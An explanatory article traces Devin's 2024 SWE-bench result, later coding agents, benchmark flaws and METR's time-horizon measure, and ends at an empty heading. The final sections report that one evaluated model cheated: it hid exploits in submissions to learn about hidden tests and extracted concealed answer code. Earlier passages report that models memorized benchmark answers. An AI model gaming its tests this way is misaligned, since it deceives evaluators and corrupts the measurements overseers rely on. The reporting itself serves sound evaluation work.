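# Devin's place in the timeline of autonomous coding agents and SWE-bench progress

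## What did Cognition claim for Devin, and how soon was it matched?

Devin is a coding agent that the startup Cognition announced on 12 March 2024 as "the first AI software engineer". A coding agent is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, that repeatedly uses tools such as a command shell, an editor and tests to finish a programming task without step-by-step human direction. Cognition's main evidence was that Devin had fixed 13.86% of a sample of issues from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports and feature requests that a group based mainly at Princeton University had published five months earlier. Three weeks after the launch, the Princeton group released its own coding agent, which was free for anyone to run and scored nearly as well.

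Scores of this kind have risen enormously since. Much of AI research is writing and running code, so forecasters now treat progress in coding agents as evidence about when AI systems might do AI research themselves. The strength of that evidence depends on what the scores measure, and Devin's score is a good one to start with because it is simple enough to analyze in detail.

The loop was new to most programmers in early 2024. GitHub Copilot, the assistant they knew, suggested the next few lines of code and left the rest to the programmer. In an agent, a layer of ordinary software called the scaffold runs each command the model writes and feeds the output back to the model, which then writes its next command. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) defines an agent by this repeated action and feedback. An agent can therefore run a program, get an error message and try something else,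 whereas a model without a loop has to write its whole answer in one go, with no feedback on whether it works.

### How SWE-bench works

Open-source projects on GitHub, the main website for shared code, keep public lists of issues, meaning bug reports and feature requests. A developer who resolves an issue submits a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code, often with new tests that check the change. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, built an exam from these records. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the accepted ones that resolved an issue and also changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests and kept a pull request only if at least one test failed before the change and passed after it, which left 2,294.

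The system being tested receives the text of the issue and the codebase from before the fix, but not the human fix or the new tests. It must produce a patch, a file that specifies which lines to change and how. The graders apply the patch, add the new tests and run the full set. The issue counts as resolved only if every test passes, including the older ones (a median of 51 per issue) that check whether the patch broke something else. The average codebase has 438,000 lines in about 3,000 files, and the human fix changes about 33 of those lines, so much of the difficulty is finding the right place to edit.

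A system's resolve rate is the share of issues it resolves, but a patch can pass the tests without being correct. *AutoCodeRover* (Zhang and Fan, 2024), a paper on a rival agent from the National University of Singapore, describes a manual check of 78 issues for which that agent had produced passing patches. For 51 of them, the agent had produced a patch equivalent to the developers' own fix. For the other 27, its patches passed the tests but did not do what the developers intended.

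Jimenez and colleagues ran their first experiments without an agent loop. A whole codebase does not fit into a model's input, so a keyword search picked out the files that most resembled the issue, and the model wrote its patch from those. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the issues. In an easier version, the researchers gave each model exactly the files that the human fix had changed, and Claude 2 resolved 4.8%. Cognition later used these figures as its "unassisted" and "assisted" baselines.

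### The launch and the technical report

*Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024) described Devin as having a shell, a code editor and a web browser inside an isolated computer. Cognition's demonstrations showed it building and publishing a small website, setting up the training of a language model from a link to a code repository, and doing a computer-vision job from the freelance marketplace Upwork. Few people outside the company could check any of this, because access was through a waiting list. The Bloomberg reporter Ashlee Vance tried Devin and judged it well ahead of other coding assistants in many respects, according to Freethink's *Startup unveils "world's first" complete AI software engineer*. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Devin* includes a reaction from Aravind Srinivas, the head of the search company Perplexity, who called it the first agent demo that seemed to reach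 human level and work reliably. But Cognition chose which runs to show in its demos, and the benchmark score was its only claim based on a defined procedure.

Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) followed on 15 March and described that procedure. To save time, Cognition tested Devin on 570 of the 2,294 issues, chosen at random. For each issue, Devin received a standard prompt with the issue's text and a copy of the codebase, and had 45 minutes with no further human input. Devin was not told which files to edit. Cognition had removed all later history from the copy and cut its link to GitHub so that Devin could not fetch the fix. After each run, the graders restored any test files Devin had altered, added the hidden tests and ran them. Devin fixed 79 of the 570 issues, or 13.86%.

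One of the 79, from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, shows how the loop helps. The issue's author had suggested a line of code, and Devin added it exactly where the author said, but the line used a variable that had not yet been defined at that point. A model that couldn't run its code would have submitted this broken patch. Devin copied the issue's example into a test file, ran it, got errors, then corrected the code and reran the test until it passed.

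A failure from the same library was a near miss. The issue asked for a new option on every dataset loader. Devin edited several of them correctly but overlooked two files, so the tests failed and Devin got no credit for the issue. Other failures were not close. On a problem in the algebra system sympy that involved rounding numbers up and down, Devin edited the wrong class and changed one comparison operator where the fix needed four.

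Wu compared Devin's 13.86% with the unassisted baseline of 1.96%, which makes the result look like a sevenfold jump. Cognition's technical report was more careful. Like the unassisted models, Devin received no list of files, but it could explore the whole codebase, which no earlier entrant could do. Cognition concluded that neither baseline was "strictly comparable" and used the stronger one, 4.80%, in its chart. That was a reasonable choice, but the main problem remained that both baselines came from models that answered once, with no agent loop. The baselines were also becoming outdated. Jimenez and colleagues later reported 3.79% for Claude 3 Opus, a newer Anthropic model, with the keyword search. Measuring how much Devin's design contributed would require testing the same model with and without the agent loop, and Cognition did not disclose which models Devin ran on.

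Cognition also gave Devin the hidden tests in advance on 100 sampled issues, and the resolve rate rose to 23%. It rightly declined to compare this figure with the others, since Devin had seen the tests used to grade it. The experiment revealed a flaw in the benchmark. The hidden test for one issue in the web framework Django passed only if an error message had an exact wording that nobody could guess from the issue. A perfect score was therefore impossible without the tests, and a later subset, SWE-bench Verified, was meant to exclude such cases.

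Another concern is contamination, the presence of a benchmark's problems or answers in a model's training data. Cognition acknowledged that Devin's underlying models had trained on data from these projects, but correctly noted that the baseline models had the same problem. Devin also had a browser, so it might have found the published fixes online. Cognition inspected the successful runs by hand and reported that this had not happened.

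### SWE-agent

The Princeton group's agent was called SWE-agent. SWE-bench's *Press*, the project's list of talks and coverage, dates Ofir Press's "deep dive" on the agent to 2 April 2024, three weeks after Devin's launch. The notes accompanying SWE-agent's code reported a score of 12.29% on the full set of 2,294 issues. The Decoder's *Open-source AI agent SWE-agent nips at the heels* compared the free program with Devin, a product with a waiting list and $21 million of new funding. Their scores were within two percentage points of each other. The group had been building SWE-agent for about six months, since well before Devin's launch.

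The idea behind SWE-agent is that a language model needs different tools from a person. Yang and colleagues call the set of commands and feedback formats through which a model operates a computer the agent-computer interface. A plain Linux shell serves models badly. It can flood them with output, it has no simple command for changing a few lines in the middle of a file, and it gives no warning when an edit breaks the program. So they built a small set of commands on top of the shell:

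- A file viewer shows at most 100 lines at a time, with line numbers and a count of the lines above and below.
- Search commands return short lists. If there are more than 50 hits, the model gets none of them and a suggestion to search more narrowly.
- An editor replaces a range of lines in a single command and then displays the result. A syntax check runs on every edit, and the editor discards any edit that fails it and shows the model the error.

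The scaffold also shortens the session history given to the model by reducing each output before the last five to one line. At every step, the model writes a short thought and one command. A typical successful run begins by reproducing the bug or searching for its source, then alternates between editing and running the code.

The paper's final figure with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo was 286 of 2,294 issues resolved, or 12.47%. With Claude 3 Opus it was 10.46%, although the group had tuned the interface for GPT-4 Turbo. The paper also included a comparison that Cognition's report lacked: with keyword search and no loop, GPT-4 Turbo resolved 1.31% of the same issues and Claude 3 Opus 3.79%. The loop and its tools therefore raised GPT-4 Turbo's score more than ninefold and Claude 3 Opus's nearly threefold, with no change to either model. Most of Devin's lead over its baselines probably came from its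 loop and tools too.

Yang and colleagues tested how much of the improvement came from SWE-agent's special interface rather than from having a loop at all. On SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 simpler issues, SWE-agent resolved 18.0% and an agent with only the plain shell resolved 7.3%, a difference of 10.7 percentage points that they present as their headline result. But SWE-agent's prompt included a worked demonstration and that shell agent's did not. The shell agent resolved 11.0% with a demonstration, and SWE-agent resolved 16.3% without one. The interface therefore added 7 points when both agents had demonstrations and 9 when neither did, which is still a large gain but somewhat smaller than the headline figure.

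They also tested changes to individual parts of the interface. Removing the editor lowered the score by 7.7 points, removing only the syntax check lowered it by 3.0, and showing the whole file instead of 100 lines lowered it by 5.3. A search tool that stepped through hits one at a time, as editors for humans do, reduced the score to 12.0%, below the 15.7% of an agent with no special search tool, because the model looked at every hit until its budget or memory ran out. On 300 issues, a three-point difference is only nine issues, so the smaller effects deserve some caution.

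### Could the benchmark rank the two?

Devin's 13.86% is higher than SWE-agent's 12.47%, but the difference could be sampling error. Devin was scored on 570 issues, so its standard error is the square root of 0.1386 × 0.8614 / 570, or 1.45 percentage points. This gives a 95% interval of about 11.0% to 16.7%, which includes SWE-agent's score. SWE-agent's own standard error, on the larger set, is 0.69 points. If the two samples are treated as independent, the 1.39-point gap has a standard error of 1.60 points, and two equally good agents would differ by 1.39 points or more over a third of the time.

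The samples are not really independent, because Devin's 570 issues are part of the 2,294. It is better to compare both agents on the same issues, and Zhang and Fan did so, using Devin's published results and SWE-agent's:

| Agent | Issues | Fixed | Resolve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devin | Devin's 570 | 79 | 13.86% |
| SWE-agent | Devin's 570 | 77 | 13.51% |
| AutoCodeRover | Devin's 570 | 72 | 12.63% |
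| SWE-agent | all 2,294 | 286 | 12.47% |
| AutoCodeRover | all 2,294 | 285 | 12.42% |

On the issues in Devin's sample, its lead over SWE-agent shrinks to two issues. The random sample was slightly easier for SWE-agent than the rest of the benchmark. SWE-agent resolved 13.5% of the sample and about 12.1% of the other issues, so about three quarters of the original gap came from which issues Cognition happened to draw. A two-issue difference is too small to show which agent is better. Even if Devin fixed everything SWE-agent fixed and two more, which is the most favourable pattern for Devin, the difference would be only 1.4 standard errors. The agents also worked under different limits, 45 minutes per issue for Devin and $4 of model use for SWE-agent, and Yang and colleagues found that repeated runs of SWE-agent could fix noticeably different issues even when the total hardly changed.

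Other academic systems also reached this level. *MAGIS* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reported 13.94% in March, before SWE-agent's release, using a team of GPT-4 agents in roles such as manager and developer. That is nominally above Devin's score, but MAGIS was given the names of the files to edit and comments that developers had written before the fix. Without the comments it scored 10.28%. On the 140 issues that its sample shared with Devin's, MAGIS fixed 21 and Devin 18. AutoCodeRover followed in April. It took about four minutes and cost about 45 cents per issue, while Devin averaged over ten minutes. All three academic systems ran on versions of GPT-4 that anyone could pay to use. Within about a month, several small groups had reached roughly the same score with different designs, which suggests that models already on sale could do this much with a reasonable scaffold.

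### In what sense was Devin first?

Attempts to automate program repair predate Devin. Zhang and Fan describe a decade of this work, including systems such as GenProg that mutate a faulty program until it passes its tests. Those methods needed a good existing set of tests and did not use the text of the bug report. More recent versions that used language models often assumed that someone had already located the faulty lines.

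Devin was also not the first agent built on a language model to write programs. Users wrote and debugged code with AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent from 2023, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Coding Agents Proliferate* (2024). MetaGPT and ChatDev, also from 2023, simulated whole software companies, with agents that passed requirements and code to one another. The closest precedent is probably GPT Pilot, which builds complete applications from a description. It was announced on 23 August 2023, according to the AI Agent Index's *Pythagora-v1 (GPT-Pilot)* entry. Turing Post's profile of Cognition places Devin's breakthrough prototype about four months later, around Christmas.

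Other projects also claimed to be first. GPT Pilot's repository record at Ecosyste.ms carries the tagline "The first real AI developer", although the record dates from 2025 and the wording may be later than the code. Its makers' launch notice at Y Combinator, the startup investor, uses the phrase "first complete AI developer". In May 2024, two months after Devin, Yang and colleagues wrote that to the best of their knowledge SWE-agent was the first work to explore language agents for end-to-end software engineering. That may be true of published research with open code.

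Devin seems to have been the first agent with a publicly reported double-digit score on changing existing code, a narrower claim that holds up better. Most working programmers are paid to do this kind of work, but Tao and colleagues point out that MetaGPT and ChatDev start from an empty folder and rarely do it. Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, later made roughly the same claim in *Progress in coding agents has largely been driven by progress in evals*, which describes Devin as the first to reach 13% on SWE-bench. This was a real achievement, but Devin had almost no competition. Notes to an interview with John Yang on Latent Space, a podcast for AI engineers, describe the benchmark as "mostly ignored" until Devin's launch set off a race.

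Within days of the launch, Gergely Orosz questioned the term "software engineer" in *Is the "AI developer" a threat to jobs*. He pointed out that an agent that resolves about one issue in seven gets stuck on the other six, and said he would expect a junior engineer to do at least as well and a senior one to resolve nearly all the issues. Those expectations are guesses, since nobody had tested human engineers on SWE-bench under the same conditions. Orosz also offered a commercial explanation for the title. Copilot already had 1.3 million paying users at a price that was hard to beat, so a startup offering only a better assistant would have struggled to get attention.

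## How did scores rise after 2024, and what did they fail to show?

By August 2024 the best agents resolved 20% of SWE-bench, but nobody knew how many of its tasks could be solved at all. OpenAI used the benchmark to track how well its models could act on their own, one of the risks it monitors. Impossible tasks would make the models look less capable than they were.

Cognition had already found one such question in Django, and OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives another, from scikit-learn. The issue reported that a function ignored one of its options, but the hidden test checked for the exact wording of a warning that the option was obsolete, so an agent that only made the option work would have failed.

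To remove such cases, OpenAI and the SWE-bench team had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 issues drawn at random from the benchmark. Three developers rated each issue from 0 to 3 on whether its description was too vague, and again on whether its tests would reject valid fixes. A single rating of 2 or 3 excluded an issue. The developers flagged 38.3% of the issues for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests, and the screening removed 68.3% in all. That left about 540, of which 500 became SWE-bench Verified, published on 13 August 2024.

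The new set was easier as well as fairer. The developers estimated that only 45 of the 500 issues would take an experienced engineer more than an hour, and that 196 would take less than 15 minutes. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, scored 16% on the original benchmark with the best open scaffold and 33.2% on Verified. Scores also rose among issues of similar difficulty, so the larger share of easy issues doesn't explain the whole increase. Verified scores therefore can't be compared directly with Devin's 13.86%, which came from unscreened issues. If the original Devin's score had risen by the same ratio as GPT-4o's, it would have been about 29%, but this is a rough guess because the ratio may differ between agents.

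### Claude Code and Codex

In 2024 most of the effort went into scaffolds, the software around the model. OpenAI noted that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the scaffold. But in October, Anthropic reported that an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49% on SWE-bench Verified with a deliberately simple scaffold. The previous best was 45%. The scaffold consisted of a prompt, a tool for running shell commands and a tool for viewing and editing files. Anthropic still designed the tools carefully. For instance, the editing tool replaced text only if it occurred exactly once in the file, and otherwise returned an error so the model could try again. The model decided everything else, including when to stop, and some runs took more than 100 steps.

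Anthropic then began to supply the agent itself. *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, dated 24 February 2025, introduced a new model and a tool that runs in a programmer's terminal, where it can search and edit code, run tests and submit changes to GitHub. Cognition and the Princeton group had built their agents around other companies' models. A company that makes both the model and the agent can train one to suit the other, but it also competes with its own customers. Cognition was one of those customers, and Anthropic's announcement cites its early testing, in which the new Claude was far better than any other model at planning code changes.

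OpenAI followed on 16 May 2025 with Codex, an agent that works on a copy of the user's code in an isolated cloud computer with no internet access. According to a safety document (OpenAI, 2025), the company trained the underlying model, codex-1, by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, some procedure scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Programming suits this method well because tests can do much of the scoring automatically. OpenAI trained codex-1 to rerun tests until they passed and to write code in a style that people would accept in a pull request. SWE-agent had relied on its scaffold and prompt to get a general-purpose model to test and correct its code, whereas codex-1 was trained to do so. Anthropic's launch announcement for Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentions a shift of focus from competition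 problems to real-world tasks but doesn't describe this kind of training.

Anthropic's *The best AI for developers* and DeepLearning.AI's article on Codex, *Your Robot Dev Team*, give the makers' figures for these models. For later models, There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified* lists the scores their makers reported.

| Date | Model | Score on Verified | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | GPT-4o, best open scaffold | 33.2% | OpenAI |
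| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | 49% | Anthropic |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 70.3% | Anthropic |
| May 2025 | codex-1 | 72.1% | *Your Robot Dev Team* |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | There's An AI For That |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.6% | There's An AI For That |

The overall rise is far too large to be an artifact of changing test conditions, but those changes mean that small differences between rows tell us little. Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues* gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet 63.7% rather than 70.3%, from a run without a custom scaffold. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* leaves 23 of the 500 issues out of codex-1's score because they would not run on the company's computers. Codex-1 would have scored 68.8% if it had failed all 23 and 73.4% if it had solved them all. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 70.3% falls between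 these scores, so it is unclear whether codex-1 set a record.

### Faulty tests and memorized answers

Progress on Verified slowed in late 2025. Anthropic's next model after Opus 4.5 scored practically the same, at 80.8%, or 81.42% with a modified prompt and results averaged over 25 trials. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark it had helped create. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: many of the remaining issues had faulty tests, and models had seen some of the answers in training.

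OpenAI had audited 138 issues that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each issue, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests were too narrow. One test for pylint, a code-checking tool, imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that was not in the issue, so any fix that used another name failed. Other tests covered more than the issue described. One sympy pull request had fixed three bugs, and the hidden tests covered all three, but the agent received a description of only one.

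The developers who screened the issues in 2024 had been looking for these faults but missed many of them. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests of AI models, also underestimated the problem and was once confident that only 5–10% of Verified was flawed. The 82 flawed issues in OpenAI's audit (59.4% of 138) make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark, even if all the issues OpenAI didn't audit are sound. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

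If those 82 issues were truly impossible to solve without extra information, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, below Claude Opus 4.7's 87.6%. Assuming that Anthropic ran all 500 issues, the model must have solved at least 20 that OpenAI's reviewers considered extremely difficult or impossible. Some of these may have been good guesses about what the developers wanted. But OpenAI found another explanation, memory, when its own GPT-5.2 solved 31 nearly impossible issues. One of them, in Django, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue did not ask for. The model wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

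OpenAI looked for contamination more widely by giving GPT-5 the details of each issue, including the official fix, and up to 15 turns to find out what another model could recall about it. A judge model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. Every model tested had memorized at least some of the material. GPT-5.2 produced the essential change from a fragment of the description, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the text of an issue and its fix from little more than the issue's ID number.

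OpenAI concluded that gains on Verified no longer reflected meaningful improvements in real-world ability. This conclusion goes further than its evidence. The examples show that models remember some of the answers, but OpenAI did not estimate how many points this adds to a score. OpenAI also had a commercial interest, since Anthropic held the record at the time. Still, anyone can check the faulty tests it published, and a benchmark with this many faults is a poor way to distinguish a model that scores 81% from one that scores 88%.

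OpenAI instead recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks and had shown fewer and milder cases of contamination in OpenAI's test. The recommendation lasted less than five months. The best score on Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit much like the earlier one. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by humans judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and in a separate review, with five engineers per task, 249 were judged broken (34.1%). The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports one case in which the task description called for one space but the hidden test required two. An independent audit, described in a comment on the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of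 unsolvable tasks lower, at 15–24%.

Some of these faults can raise scores. For 9.4% of the benchmark, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so incomplete fixes could pass. If the other broken tasks were impossible to pass fairly, the highest fair score would be about 75%, which the best models had already exceeded. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July 2026, according to Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026). It did not name a replacement but called for new benchmarks written by experienced developers specifically for testing models.

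### Would developers use the code?

Even a flawless set of tests would only check whether code works. Programmers also care whether it is readable, fits the rest of the project and saves them time. Staff at Answer.AI, a research lab, published an early report on this after trying Devin for a month around the time Cognition opened it to all customers in December 2024. Their report, *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025), covers 20 tasks, of which 3 succeeded, 14 failed and 3 were inconclusive.

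The successes were a planet position tracker, a script that moved data from Notion to Google Sheets, and research for a chatbot. Devin failed all five attempts to change an existing project, which is the kind of work SWE-bench tests. At least three of the five involved nbdev, an unusual system for writing software in notebooks, so Answer.AI's projects were probably harder for Devin than most. The team was more bothered that they could not predict which tasks would work and that Devin did not stop when it should have. It spent over a day on a deployment that the hosting service did not support. On another task, a team member worked with Devin for several hours, gave up and wrote the feature alone in about 90 minutes.

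With only 20 tasks, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 38%, and the team chose and judged the tasks themselves. Devin has also changed a great deal since then. Cognition says in *Devin's 2025 Performance Review*, which its partner WWT republished, that the share of Devin's pull requests that customers merge into their code had doubled in a year. But Cognition sells Devin, and the share could have risen simply because customers learned which tasks to give it.

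METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, ran a more controlled study, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, who decide which changes those projects accept, reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for issues in Verified. All but 31 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, and they did not know who or what had written each patch.

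The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, even though the projects had once merged every one, so some rejections reflect only taste or changed standards. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. The average adjusted acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the average test score, and the unadjusted rate was 35 points below. The maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches included poor style, breaking other code and not fixing the bug. In the 2024 manual check of AutoCodeRover, about a third of the passing patches similarly did not do what the developers intended.

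METR does not read this as a limit on what the models can do, because each model had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would get comments and revise. Better prompts might also have fixed many of the style problems. However, METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favored the models. The gap seemed to be growing, with acceptance improving 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, as one might expect if companies train models to pass tests. But this result is weak, because the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR counts only models that were the best at their release. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may have changed since.

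*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes Cognition's benchmark for whether maintainers would accept a patch. Its 150 tasks come from 36 open-source projects, whose maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task and wrote the grading criteria. Some criteria are blockers, requirements a patch must meet for a maintainer to accept it. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and other patches get a weighted score for correctness, tests, style and staying within the scope of the task. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50.

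Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, welcomed the difficulty in his newsletter, *Import AI 461* (2026), but guessed that it might last only a year. He was roughly right, since Cognition released a harder version after less than five months. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has tasks whose reference solutions change 89% more lines of code than in version 1.1, and it gives more weight to thoroughness. For example, if an issue reports a bug in one place and a similar function nearby has the same bug, the agent should fix both without being told. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%, and no other model in the published comparison reached 30%.

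Cognition sells a coding agent, so it has reasons to want a benchmark on which models still fall short. Its announcement opens by arguing that automated software engineering is far from solved, which is also an argument for buying a product built around the models. Outsiders have done little to check the scores. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page, for example, takes its results from Cognition. However, the results do not favor Cognition's own model, SWE-2, which scored 50.0% on version 1.1, less than five points behind Opus 5.5, and 23.9% on version 2.0, almost 22 points behind. So models with similar scores on one coding benchmark can be far apart on a harder one. The comparison does not include Devin itself.

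### Devin in late 2026

Devin became a different kind of product in November 2026, when Cognition introduced Devin Bots, which manage teams of Devin agents over days or weeks. *Cognition launches Devin Bots to compete with OpenAI's Dots and Anthropic's Duet* (Shao, 2026) describes how a user can ask a Bot for an Android version of an iPhone app, and the Bot divides up the work, assigns it to agents and keeps the Android app up to date as the original changes. The Bot joins the team's Slack channel and contacts people when it needs a decision. Each Bot chooses among models from several companies, including Cognition's own, and gives routine code to the cheaper ones. OpenAI and Anthropic are therefore Cognition's suppliers as well as its rivals, and improvements to Codex or Claude Code give customers less reason to pay for Devin.

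On 3 December 2026, Cognition (2026) announced that it had raised over $3 billion at a valuation of $78 billion, up from the $48 billion that Shao reported 16 days earlier. It said that its revenue was running at more than $1.4 billion a year, up from nearly $900 million at its previous funding round in September, and that the number of Devin's pull requests merged each day had almost doubled since then. The company's own figures show strong demand for Devin, but they don't measure its technical rank among coding agents.

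## What does METR's time horizon measure, and how reliable is the trend?

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, at which an agent should succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed in about half of its attempts at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The measure has no fixed ceiling, whereas a SWE-bench Verified score can't go above 100% and gives little idea of how large a job an agent can handle.

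### How METR calculates a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures the time each task takes a human. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so one hour and four hours average to two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that most tasks had about four human attempts. But for 29% of the 228 tasks, METR had no valid human time, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate.

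Each agent then attempts every task six times. The tasks include writing a function to a specification and training a classifier. A program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR also searches the runs for cheating, and human reviewers decide whether to change the score.

For each model, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. If t is the human time in minutes and p is the probability of success, the formula is:

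ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. The number a reflects the model's general ability, and b is how much the log odds fall each time the task doubles in length. Since the formula uses the logarithm of time, going from 5 to 10 minutes lowers the log odds by the same amount as going from 5 to 10 hours. At a 50% success rate the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2 to the power a/b. At 80% the odds are 4 to 1, and their logarithm is 1.39.

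A time horizon measures task difficulty, though people often mistake it for the time an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR also requires long tasks to be hard to split up. A thousand one-hour math problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in an hour. A typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem.

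### A worked example

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). These two numbers determine the slope of the curve, b. From 25 to 137 minutes is 2.45 doublings, over which the log odds of success fall from 1.39 to zero, so b is 1.39 / 2.45, or about 0.56. Each doubling of task length therefore cuts GPT-5's odds of success by a little over 40%.

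An eight-hour task takes 480 minutes, which is 1.81 doublings beyond 137 minutes. The log odds of success there are −0.56 × 1.81, or about −1.02, which is a 26% chance. So a model with a horizon of a little over two hours should still complete some tasks that take people a full working day. The same curve gives GPT-5 a 99% horizon of only half a minute. METR does not publish 99% horizons, partly because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

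The 26% is an average over tasks of that length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all the models. In 83% of cases, a model's repeated runs at a task either all succeeded or all failed, whereas the curve would predict about 60% if the runs were independent. Whether an agent succeeds evidently depends a good deal on features of the task other than its length.

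The 80% horizon is also less reliable than the 50% one. METR (2026) explains that the top and bottom of a two-parameter curve cannot vary independently. If a new model gets better at very long tasks, the fitted curve flattens, and the model's 80% horizon can fall even though it is no worse at short tasks.

### From four minutes to sixteen hours

Models available when Devin appeared in March 2024 had horizons of about 4 minutes, based on Nguyen and Fithian's figure for GPT-4. They give looking up a fact on Google as an example of a task of this length.

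A year later, Kwa and colleagues reported that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They repeated the analysis on SWE-bench Verified, using estimates of how long each issue would take a developer, and again found exponential growth, but with a shorter doubling time. They attributed the difference to estimates that were too low, particularly for the easier issues, which would make early models' horizons too short and the growth since then too steep.

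In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. On the new suite, the time horizon has doubled about every 4.3 months since 2023, or grown roughly sevenfold a year. The seven-month figure covers a longer period, so most of the difference may be a real acceleration. The 2025 paper had already suggested that the doubling time since 2024 might be three to five months, but *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the revision, points out that only six data points supported this then.

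METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours and 50 minutes, the example used in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with one of the 2025 paper's authors. The next model in the series, Opus 4.6, came out two and a half months later with an estimate of about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, warned in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* against taking that number literally. Its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

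| METR's estimate published | Model | 50% horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3 | 1 h 32 min | tdo |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | 1 h 50 min | tdo |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | tdo |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 50 min | AXRP |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | Cotra |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | METR |

The intervals grew because there were few tasks left that the models failed. To estimate the task length at which a model's success rate crosses 50%, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that length, but only 5 of its 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer. The interval for Claude Mythos Preview was 8.5 to 55 hours, a range of 2.7 doublings. At 4.3 months per doubling, that uncertainty equals almost a year of progress. METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

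Cheating has also made time horizons harder to measure. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. On one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted concealed source code that described the expected answer. METR concluded that the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it detected and scored such runs. When a model cheats, METR may not learn whether it could have done the task honestly, so it is unclear whether to score the run as a success or a failure.

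### The update of November 2026

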